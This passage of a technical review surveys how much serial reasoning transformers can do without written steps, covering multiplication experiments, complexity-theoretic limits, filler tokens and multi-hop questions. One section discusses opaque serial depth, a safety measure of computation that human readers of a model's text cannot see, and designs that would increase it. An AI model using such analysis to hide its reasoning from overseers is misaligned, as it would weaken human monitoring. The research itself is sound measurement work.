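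Two layers are therefore enough to multiply four-digit numbers directly. The network trained in the standard way was large enough, but its training never reached a solution. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and eventually the third from the right. It never learned the four remaining middle digits, even with further training after they were the only source of error left. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, meaning that no small change to the network's parameters improves its answers, although a very different set of parameters would.

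The successful network had learned which digits of the question affect each digit of the answer. Changing one digit of the question changed the scores for every answer digit that depended on it. In the network that failed, the scores for the middle digits of the answer did not change as they should have when earlier digits of the question changed.

The successful network uses attention to store and retrieve products of digits. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each number and stores their product in the hidden state of the current token. In the second layer, attention retrieves the products needed for the next answer digit. The third digit from the right, for example, needs a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus a carry. The network stores a₂b₀ at the token for b₀ and the other two products at the token for b₂.

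This network also stored digits as waves. One component of its hidden states separated even digits from odd ones, and two others arranged each group of five digits in a pentagon. Bai and colleagues found no such pattern in the network that failed. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared even in a network trained only on multiplication.

To check their explanation, the researchers tried to repair the standard training. In each column, the total t determines both the digit to write and the carry to pass on. They gave a new two-layer network the extra task of predicting this total, which they call the running sum:

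$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{LM} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - t_k\right)^2$$

The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong token. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty for errors in the running sum z, which the network predicts from H = 2 heads in its second layer. With this added penalty, the network reached 99% accuracy, although its training examples never contained written steps. It learned the outer digits first, then the inner ones. This result strongly supports the diagnosis, but the fix requires already knowing which intermediate result the network needs. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it is specific to multiplication.

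### The same problem on a grid

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) disputes the idea that multiplication inherently requires a model to connect distant digits. (This is not the Wei who studied chain-of-thought prompting.) When long multiplication is laid out on paper, each step involves only a few neighbouring digits. Wei argues that the distance comes from writing the numbers in a single line and giving the problem to a transformer.

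Wei's alternative multiplies binary numbers on a grid. The cell in row i and column j starts with the product of digits aᵢ and bⱼ. At every step, each value moves one row down and one column to the left until it reaches the first column, where it is added to the other digit products with the same place value. Each cell in the first column keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, all four digit products are 1. The first column, read from the units down, goes from 1, 1, 0, 0 to 1, 2, 1, 0, then to 1, 0, 2, 0 and then to 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9 in binary.

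A neural cellular automaton, a network that repeatedly applies one local rule to every cell, learned this procedure with only 321 parameters. Wei trained it on numbers of two to six binary digits. It made no errors at any length tested, up to 4,096 binary digits, or 2,467 decimal ones. Each test at the greater lengths used 50 random pairs.

The result shows that a very small network can learn to multiply, but not that transformers fail because the digits are written in a single line. The grid already contains every digit product when the network starts, whereas the network that failed in Bai and colleagues' work had to learn which digits to combine. The automaton also applies its rule roughly n + 2 times to n-digit numbers, so longer numbers get more steps, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

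The layout isn't enough by itself, either. Wei gave the same grid to small transformers and to Mamba, another type of network for processing sequences. They learned to predict a single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei argues that layout and architecture are a single choice and have to fit each other. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the layout. Wei didn't test language models or decimal numbers, and the transformers had only 6,625 parameters.

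Other changes to training can help without a grid. Wei cites a 2024 experiment in which Qiu and colleagues raised accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers from 0% to 99.9% by combining several known techniques, such as reversing the digits, adding layers and starting with short numbers. This fits the finding of Bai and colleagues that, at a fixed length, models struggle to learn the method rather than lack the capacity for it.

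### Multiplication in large pretrained models

The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a summary of the work by Bai and colleagues, makes a much broader claim. It reports that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication, and that a model under standard training doesn't improve, however large it is. The experiment can't support this, because it compared two-layer and 12-layer networks trained only on multiplication. Bai and colleagues themselves cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95% accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model of Zhu and colleagues failed completely at such products without written steps, so size alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model succeeds.

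Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, tested large models on multiplication problems of varying difficulty. They defined difficulty as the total number of digits in the two factors times the number of nonzero digits. Multiplying two four-digit numbers without zeros has a difficulty of 8 × 8 = 64. For each model, they fitted a curve relating accuracy to difficulty. The last column below gives the fitted accuracy at a difficulty of 64.

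| Model | Difficulty at which accuracy falls to 50% | Estimated accuracy, four digits by four |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51 | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 72% |

The estimates are rough, since difficulty explains only about 40% to 65% of the variation in these models' results. But they clearly contradict the claim that all leading systems fail at this task. Because the experiment did not prevent the models from writing steps, the estimates don't show how well the models multiply in their hidden states, and they neither confirm nor refute Bai and colleagues' explanation for small networks.

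Reading the numbers was not the main difficulty. When Balter and colleagues spelled the numbers out as words, which changes the tokens completely, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell to 50% at a difficulty of 53, and GPT-5.4's fell to 50% at 68 instead of 69. Models also recognised numbers in images more than 99% of the time, even when they could not multiply them.

The researchers also tried to make the two Qwen models stick to one method. They trained small add-ons, each on about 1,000 worked examples of column multiplication, splitting a number by place value, or rounding and then correcting. With the add-ons, the smaller model solved one problem it had previously got wrong but failed 113 it had previously solved. For the larger model, the counts were four and 117. An add-on that taught only the style of worked solutions also did far more harm than good, so the damage may come from the artificial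 examples rather than from any one method. In the errors the researchers could classify, the models had left out a digit product or other partial result, and none of these errors was a dropped carry.

The evidence on how large models multiply internally covers only small numbers. Nikankin and colleagues included products of up to 1,000 in their study of Llama 3 and found narrow rules for multiplication too. It is not known whether larger models also store digit products at earlier tokens and retrieve them later, as the successful two-layer network does.

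Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in the tests by Balter and colleagues. It made no mistakes up to a difficulty of 100 and began to falter only at around 360, with products such as 1632178320 × 5683473970. This result probably depended on written steps, since the model produced at least ten times as many tokens as the others.

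## What a fixed number of layers can compute, and what written steps add

The small networks that failed at four-digit multiplication had enough layers to succeed, so their training caused the failure. Other problems may be out of reach however good the training is, because the number of layers stays fixed as the problem grows. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they require, helps identify such problems. The relevant resource here is serial depth, the number of computations that must happen one after another because each depends on the previous result.

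### Rows of gates

Gates are simple devices that each output a 1 or a 0, and they can be arranged in rows. Gates in the first row read the input, and gates in later rows read the outputs of earlier rows. An AND gate outputs a 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. These gates can read any number of inputs, while a NOT gate reverses a single input. All the gates in a row work at once. For longer inputs the rows may get wider, but the number of rows must stay the same, and the total number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

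TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC0, whose circuits can't compute, for inputs of every length, whether most of the bits are 1s.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only TC0 functions in one forward pass. Limited precision means that the bits in each internal number grow with the logarithm of the text's length, so doubling the text adds only a constant number of bits. That is enough to number the tokens and average over them. Averaging over many tokens is the step that needs majority gates. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a few rows of gates, so a fixed number of layers gives a fixed number of rows.

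The result doesn't depend much on precision. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC0*, extended it to precision far beyond practical levels. At lower precision, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that a transformer whose numbers have a constant number of bits is confined to AC0. They note that the 16-bit format of Meta's Llama 2 can't represent 257, so the model can't average evenly over 257 tokens.

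Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the transformer's parallelism. A transformer processes all the tokens of a text at once, which makes training on enormous amounts of text affordable. They expect similar limits in any other design parallel enough to train at that scale.

TC0 contains the multiplication and division of binary numbers of any length, and the addition of a long list of numbers. So models' difficulty with long products is not evidence that they have reached this limit.

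### Five objects and a long list of shuffles

A better candidate is a problem about rearranging five objects. Given a long list of shuffles, the task is to find the final arrangement. Here is a short example:

| Shuffle | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the first two | B A C D E |
| Move the last to the front | E B A C D |
| Reverse the order | D C A B E |

The order of the shuffles matters. If the first two trade places, the arrangement after both is A E B C D instead of E B A C D. Order doesn't matter when adding a list of numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, so a network can total everything at once. No one knows how to reduce a list of five-object shuffles to counting in this way, though it is possible with four objects or fewer.

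A network can shorten the work by combining each pair of neighbouring shuffles into one, with all the pairs handled at the same time. A thousand shuffles become 500, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. But the number of rounds still grows slowly with the length of the list, so a long enough list needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform.

Nobody has ruled out a cleverer method that uses a fixed number of rounds. Barrington showed in 1986 that the five-object problem is as hard as any in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates read at most two inputs and whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. If TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1. Most complexity theorists believe they can't, but this is a conjecture.

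Similar claims about other problems depend on similar unproven conjectures. Fixed-depth transformers can't determine whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links unless TC0 also contains NL, a class thought to be larger. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (August 2026) that no one knows whether TC0 even differs from P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input length.

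### What written steps add

The problem becomes easy if the model writes down the arrangement after each shuffle, because each step then depends only on the latest arrangement and the next shuffle. Five objects have 120 arrangements, and there are 120 ways to shuffle them, so a table with 14,400 entries covers every possible step. Each forward pass only has to look up one entry, however long the list of shuffles is.

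How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the length of the input, n. Merrill and Sabharwal worked this out in their 2023 paper, and Li and colleagues did so by a different route. Together their results give the following picture:

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
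| Proportional to n | Also any problem solvable in one reading of the input with a fixed amount of memory, such as the shuffles |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic number of steps adds no computational power because a circuit can check every possible chain at once. For an input of 1,000 tokens, the base-2 logarithm is about ten. If each step is a single bit, there are 1,024 possible chains of ten steps. The circuit can contain a copy of the model for each chain, check in parallel which chain the model would write, and use the answer from that copy. For chains of 1,000 steps, the circuit would need 2^1000 copies.

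For longer chains, Li and colleagues showed that a transformer can imitate any circuit by writing the value of one gate per step. Attention fetches the two values the next gate needs from the input or from earlier steps, and the rest of the layer computes the gate's output. A circuit with a million gates takes a million steps, but its depth no longer matters because each written value is fed back into the first layer.

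These theorems show that suitable networks exist. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions assume idealised attention, which divides its weight evenly among the tokens with the highest score, and a slightly modified normalisation of the hidden states. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal also consider it impractical to run a large model for as many steps as some problems in P would take.

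Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. One, adding numbers and keeping the remainder, is in TC0. The other three seem to require serial work: combining successive shuffles of five objects, repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder, and finding the output of a logic circuit. Cryptographers rely on the assumption that repeated squaring can't be sped up by doing steps in parallel.

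Some networks learned to write the intermediate results. Because these results also gave the networks more to learn from, the researchers trained others to predict the same results without being able to read them back. On the shuffles, these networks mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five objects, while those that wrote steps did well. The extra training information therefore doesn't explain the advantage of writing. On repeated squaring, a network that wrote steps needed only one layer. Shallow networks could add numbers and keep the remainder without writing anything, although written steps helped with long inputs.

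### A limit that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit for transformers with several layers that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Their task is a chain of lookups. The prompt contains L tables followed by a query, and the entry found in one table helps determine where to look in the next:

$$i_1 = z_1(i_0), \qquad i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell, i_\ell)$$

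Here z₁ to z_L are the tables, i₀ is the starting point and the values w come from the query. The tables appear in reverse order, so the one needed last comes first. Tokens can't use information from later tokens, so the network must process that table before it can determine which entry it will need.

The proof treats each layer as a round of messages between different parts of the prompt. The size of the messages depends on the number of attention heads H, the number of values d that each head handles, and the number of bits p in each value. A transformer with L layers can't solve the task if

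$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where n is the length of the prompt. One additional layer is enough for a much smaller network to succeed. So is a chain of thought with L steps, even if the network has only one layer. This was the first proof, free of conjectures, that written steps give multi-layer transformers an advantage.

The exponent makes the condition almost impossible to meet. Solving for the length of the prompt gives

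$$n \ge (Hdp)^{2^{4L}}$$

For two of the models he tested, Kurtulush calculated how long a prompt must be before the theorem guarantees failure. The length is about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens for Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, and about $10^{10^{78}}$ for the 64-layer Qwen 2.5 32B. Even for a single layer as wide as those of the 7B model, it is about $10^{76}$ tokens. Real models may well fail at such lookups on much shorter prompts, but this theorem doesn't predict at what length.

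Kurtulush treats the theorem as motivation rather than a prediction, and sorts benchmarks into complexity classes, placing GSM8K among the hardest problems in P. This goes beyond what the theory supports, because complexity classes describe how computation grows as inputs get longer, and GSM8K problems never take more than eight steps.

### If the number of layers could grow

Conclusions about inputs of unlimited length leave open how far a real network gets. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated how many layers are enough for an input of a given length. Using the pairwise shortcut, a transformer can work through n shuffles with

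$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 shuffles, and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, apparently because it leaves out the rounding.) The same holds for any other task that takes one reading of the input and a fixed amount of memory.

They found a similar method for deciding whether two points in a network are connected. The transformer first records which points are directly linked, then finds all connections of up to two links, then four, then eight, and so on. With this method, 32 layers can handle 128 points and 80 layers about 2.1 billion. These figures are a poor guide to what language models can do, because the method needs n³ extra blank tokens for n points, or about $10^{28}$ for the larger network. It also uses some attention heads that can look ahead in the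 text, which language models don't have.

A number of layers proportional to log n is enough for the shuffles, but the same number of written steps adds nothing. Making the network wider is a poor substitute for adding layers, because a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows as a power of the input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal checked this by training transformers on 100 million lists of shuffles, drawn from the 60 shuffles that consist of an even number of swaps. For each network, they recorded the longest list on which it was at least 95% accurate, taking the best of several training runs. A six-layer network reached about 23 shuffles on their fitted curve. Doubling its width added about seven shuffles, whereas adding about five layers doubled the length. The theoretical construction needs four layers for each doubling, so the trained networks were nearly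 as efficient.

### What training finds

Trained networks don't always come that close. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on several problems with 60 possible answers each. On the same 60 shuffles, four-layer networks that wrote the running result were always right on lists of up to 128. Without written steps, networks with two, four and eight layers could track up to about 8, 30 and 110 shuffles, respectively. Merrill and Sabharwal's curve would put the limit for eight layers at only about 31, so the exact limits depend heavily on how researchers train and test the networks.

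He and colleagues define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. For long lists of these shuffles, the ceiling is 1 in 60, no better than guessing, again assuming that TC0 doesn't contain the problem. Another of their tasks has a ceiling of 100%, because a fixed-depth circuit can combine its operations exactly, but training didn't find such a circuit. Without written steps, four-layer networks got only a quarter of the lists of 128 operations right. They had learned the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the order of the operations, which narrows 60 possibilities to four, and guessed among those.

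The same gap may explain another of their results. When networks were trained to write down only every second or every few running products, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The likely reason is that a sparser chain is harder to learn from. Four-layer networks could follow about 30 shuffles in one pass when training gave them the running result at every position, so they should easily be able to combine two or three. He and colleagues instead take the drop in accuracy as evidence that a chain must grow with the input, but a chain that records every second product also grows with the input.

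So if a theorem shows that a transformer can't solve a problem, no amount of training will change that, provided the theorem's assumptions hold. A theorem that a transformer can solve a problem shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training still has to find them.

### Computation that never appears in the text

If long serial reasoning has to pass through written text, people can read and check it. AI safety researchers have therefore defined a measure of how much serial computation a model can do without writing. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of its longest chain of computation between points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. If several circuits compute the same function, the definition uses the circuit whose longest chain is shortest.

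The chain consists of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Adding eight numbers counts as three operations, because a circuit can add them in pairs, add the four sums in pairs, and then add the remaining two. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so the researchers calculate upper bounds on its depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Longer texts barely raise the bounds, and doubling the length adds eight operations in the smallest model.

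These figures are much larger than the number of layers because each layer contains many additions and multiplications in sequence, so a figure in the thousands does not mean thousands of steps of reasoning. In the constructions for shuffles, halving the number of remaining shuffles takes four whole layers.

Other designs would allow much longer chains. In the table below, which omits constant factors, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of values in a hidden state, and C the number of unwritten "latent" thoughts.

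| Design | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Network with recurrent layers, which pass a state from each token to the next | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer with latent thoughts | C × L × (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory of hidden states | No limit |

A model with latent thoughts, such as Meta's COCONUT (2024), feeds its final hidden state back into the bottom of the network instead of choosing a token. If the 1-billion-parameter Gemma worked this way for 100 steps, the bound would rise from 4,490 to about 449,000. A fixed number of latent steps still leaves a model within TC0, as He and colleagues point out. The model can escape this limit only if the number of steps grows with the input, as it does with written steps.

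Looped transformers, such as the small model Logan trained, also gain depth by running the same layers repeatedly. Text diffusion models, which revise a whole draft several times, are harder to classify. If people can read the intermediate drafts, their depth is that of a single pass, however many revisions they make.

Opaque serial depth therefore depends on which text counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that developers can apply before training begins. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material, if the model's vocabulary hasn't since grown to include new kinds of output, and if no one has altered the model to treat the text as another kind of data. A chain of thought that becomes garbled during later training still counts as readable. The measure therefore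 describes a model's design and can't show whether anyone understands what a particular model writes.

With slightly different elementary operations, they estimate the depth of a standard transformer as

$$L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17)$$

where d is the size of the hidden state and S the length of the text. A model with 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 values and a text of 8,192 tokens has a depth of about 2,500. No open model that reasons in written text exceeds 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have mostly gained serial computation by having models write more. The measure has flaws, which Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge. It gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of long sequences of operations that involve very little computation.

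The leading companies don't publish the designs of their models. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the depth of the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They also cite reports that Astra may be a looped transformer. They consider it plausible that OpenAI's previous models were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. A model that reasoned in hidden states throughout a long text would be deeper by a much larger factor.

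## How much reasoning current models do without written steps

Researchers measure how much reasoning a model can do when it must answer immediately by giving it questions of known difficulty and preventing it from writing anything before the answer. Knowing how many operations the model can chain together isn't enough to determine this amount.

### Time horizons for direct answers

In June 2026, Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought.) The questions covered mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, the use of software tools and topics in AI safety. Their measure of a question's difficulty was the time a person typically needs to answer it with pencil, paper and a calculator. For each model, they then fitted a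 curve of the form

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs to answer a question, and β determines how steeply accuracy falls as t increases. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the model answers correctly half the time.

GPT-5.5's horizon is about three minutes. Across the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). Ward and colleagues cite a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models may write out their reasoning. At these rates, the horizon grows about fourfold in two years without written steps and sixteenfold with them. The two horizons grew at similar rates until GPT-4 came out in 2023, and then diverged. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning within a forward pass.

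That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a rough comparison. The interval for direct answers includes 182 days, and the two trends come from different kinds of task. The human times are also uncertain, because Ward and colleagues had measurements for only some benchmarks and used estimates by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. Using only the questions with measured times, they got a similar doubling time of 349 days, but the interval widened to between 166 and 1,883 days. The software trend, which comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has the same weakness. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

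Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty without relying on human times. They had o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, attempt each question eight times and counted the tokens in its shortest successful chain of thought. Without written steps, GPT-5.5 correctly answers about half of the questions for which o3-mini needs 1,500 tokens. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571 days.

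Some of the benchmarks test recall, so the horizon doesn't measure reasoning alone. It may also understate what reasoning models can do, because they have had little training in answering immediately. Ward and colleagues extrapolate to a horizon of about 25 minutes by 2030, but their main trend includes few questions that take people that long.

### Which tasks benefit from written steps

An average over many benchmarks hides how much the benefit of written steps varies by task. Kurtulush, whose GSM8K results appear in the first section, also tested the same three models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Written steps raised accuracy by 55 to 68 percentage points on MATH, about as much as on GSM8K, but by at most 3.3 points on ARC. The models already got 82% to 95% of the ARC questions right when answering directly, so they had little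 room to improve, and they may have seen some of the questions in training.

On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, writing an explanation first raised two models' scores by 9 and 23 points but lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score by 29. Kurtulush has no explanation for the drop. The direct answers could be up to 256 tokens of code, which can itself hold intermediate results, so this is a poor test of reasoning without written steps.

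Within GSM8K, direct accuracy depends heavily on how many calculations a problem requires. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 32B:

| Calculations required | Problems | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The number of steps is probably the main reason for the drop. Longer problems may also be harder in other ways, but accuracy with written steps barely fell. Similarly, on MATH, the same model's direct accuracy fell from 45.5% to 15.4% as the number of equations in a problem rose, while its accuracy with written steps fell only from 88.3% to 82.7%. When Kurtulush used versions of the GSM8K problems with different names and numbers, written steps still added 60 to 65 points, so memorised answers don't explain the benefit.

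The complexity classes Kurtulush assigned to the benchmarks are rough guesses. As a check, he had another model label individual questions by the kind of computation they involve. Its labels agreed poorly with his, with a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The decline with the number of steps is informative even without the theory.

### Filler tokens

Adding meaningless text between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, gives a model more hidden states to compute with but doesn't let it write any reasoning. These filler tokens did not help LaMDA in 2022, but they help some newer models. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports large gains on questions that chain several facts together. Greenblatt had found smaller gains in mathematics in December 2025.

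The mathematics test consisted of 907 mostly easy competition problems, about two thirds of them from contests for middle-school students. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% directly and 51% with filler. Repeating the problem several times worked equally well. With reasoning, the model solved 90.6%, a much larger improvement than filler gave. Greenblatt chose fairly obscure problems because Opus 4.5 could directly answer 80% to 90% of the problems in better-known collections, regardless of difficulty. It had probably memorised many of the answers.

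Filler helps because each extra token has its own hidden state at every layer, so the network can do more computations in parallel. Suppose the question is whether any three numbers in a list add up to 100. With one filler token for every possible trio, the network can check all the trios at once and then determine whether any check succeeded. But filler doesn't let the network do more computations in sequence, because it carries no results back to the first layer. The number of layers still limits the longest chain of dependent computations.

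Theory supports this account. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes filler as making computation wider, whereas written steps make it deeper. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in TC0 if the amount of filler may grow as a power of the input length. However, a model given filler may not be able to use it. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), small transformers learned to use filler to solve problems they could not solve without it, but only with special training.

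Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined what two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute at filler tokens. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller when the models had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, 74 and 6. DeepSeek V3 improved from 21% to 24% and Kimi K2 from 27% to 36%. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected, because the computation at a token can't use information from later tokens.

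The researchers then applied the model's output function to the hidden states at the filler tokens. In the addition task, they could read the first number at early filler tokens, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, they could still read both numbers but not the sum, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

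To test whether the model uses this information, Brauer and colleagues replaced what it had stored at the filler tokens with what it had stored for a different question. On problems with one recalled number, the model then gave the other question's answer 13% of the time.

Filler's gains on the systems of equations need explaining, because the equations have to be solved in order. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared in successive layers at the last token. With filler, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over many tokens. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to help the network use its existing layers better, perhaps by leaving more room for each value.

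### Questions that chain facts together

Greenblatt's example of a two-hop question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Each lookup is a hop, and the result that connects them, here 86, is the bridge. To answer without written steps, a model has to work out the bridge in its hidden states and then use it to look up the second fact.

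Greenblatt found that GPT-4 got 9.7% of such two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer model, got 46% and 18%, or 60% and 34% with filler. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. The results for Gemini 3 Pro are somewhat uncertain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it, and estimated a just under 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

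Missing knowledge is not the main reason models fail multi-hop questions without written steps. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the individual facts right, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason in writing. Without written steps, it did worse than the older Opus 4, which got only 31% of the two-hop questions right even with filler text.

Another of Greenblatt's tests shows how much harder it is to use facts in sequence than in parallel. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of questions right when it had to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. It could look up both numbers at the same time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, which requires another lookup after the addition, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%.

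Much of this difficulty must lie in recalling a stored fact partway through the computation, rather than in a shortage of layers alone. When the prompt contained tables with all the necessary facts, and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

Smaller models can fail even when the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens each. In one test, the prompt gave three people's birth years, then added three more people with only the information of whose birth year each shared. The model had to give the birth year of one of the added people. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, and the other models all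 stayed within five points of guessing. These models had no training beyond predicting text, and Allen-Zhu recommends including simple examples of this kind early in that training.

### Why the second lookup fails

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts and many two-hop questions. They kept 5% of the facts out of the two-hop training questions, so the model learned these only as single facts. The model answered new two-hop questions correctly if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions during training, but its accuracy stayed near chance if it had learned the second fact only on its own.

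The order of the layers explains the difference. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers look up the answer and its upper layers pass it to the output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge by about layer 5, so the upper layers have to do the second lookup. They can do this only for facts they learned to look up in earlier two-hop questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by making the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so the upper layers could look up any fact the lower layers had learned. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was missing from the two-hop training questions, and to 84% when both facts were. Writing the bridge down also solves the problem, because it sends the bridge back to the bottom layer.

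Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar dependence on training when the facts were written in ordinary English. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models could recall up to 97% of the individual facts, but got only 1% to 2% of two-hop questions right, such as when someone's friend was born. Adding training text that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy to as much as 76% for those people, but did not improve it for the others. The models had apparently learned associations for particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

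Large pretrained models share some of this weakness. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts after being fine-tuned on them, but sometimes combined an invented fact with a real one.

With real facts, models don't always find the bridge before the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-J and Llama 3 8B questions with up to four hops. To see what a hidden state contained, they inserted it into another prompt and had the model continue the text. In Llama 3, the final answer to a four-hop question became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge, which became readable at layer 5.6. They did not find this reversal in two-hop questions.

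Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many names that fit the wording of the question, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. For instance, a question about a capital may make certain cities more likely before the model has identified the country. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' findings, because they paired their invented facts at random, so the wording gave no clue to the answer. But an answer can be readable in a hidden state without the model using it. When Liu and colleagues disrupted the early layers at the end of the question, this harmed GPT-J's answers more than Llama 3's, so the stronger model seems to rely less on early guesses.

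Even when Llama 3 8B had learned every fact involved, it answered only 59% of the two-hop questions and 41% of the four-hop questions correctly. Liu and colleagues found that, on the questions it got wrong, the early layers were less likely to retrieve the names needed for later hops, and attention in the later layers often failed to favour the final answer over the intermediate ones.

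## How reasoning models are trained

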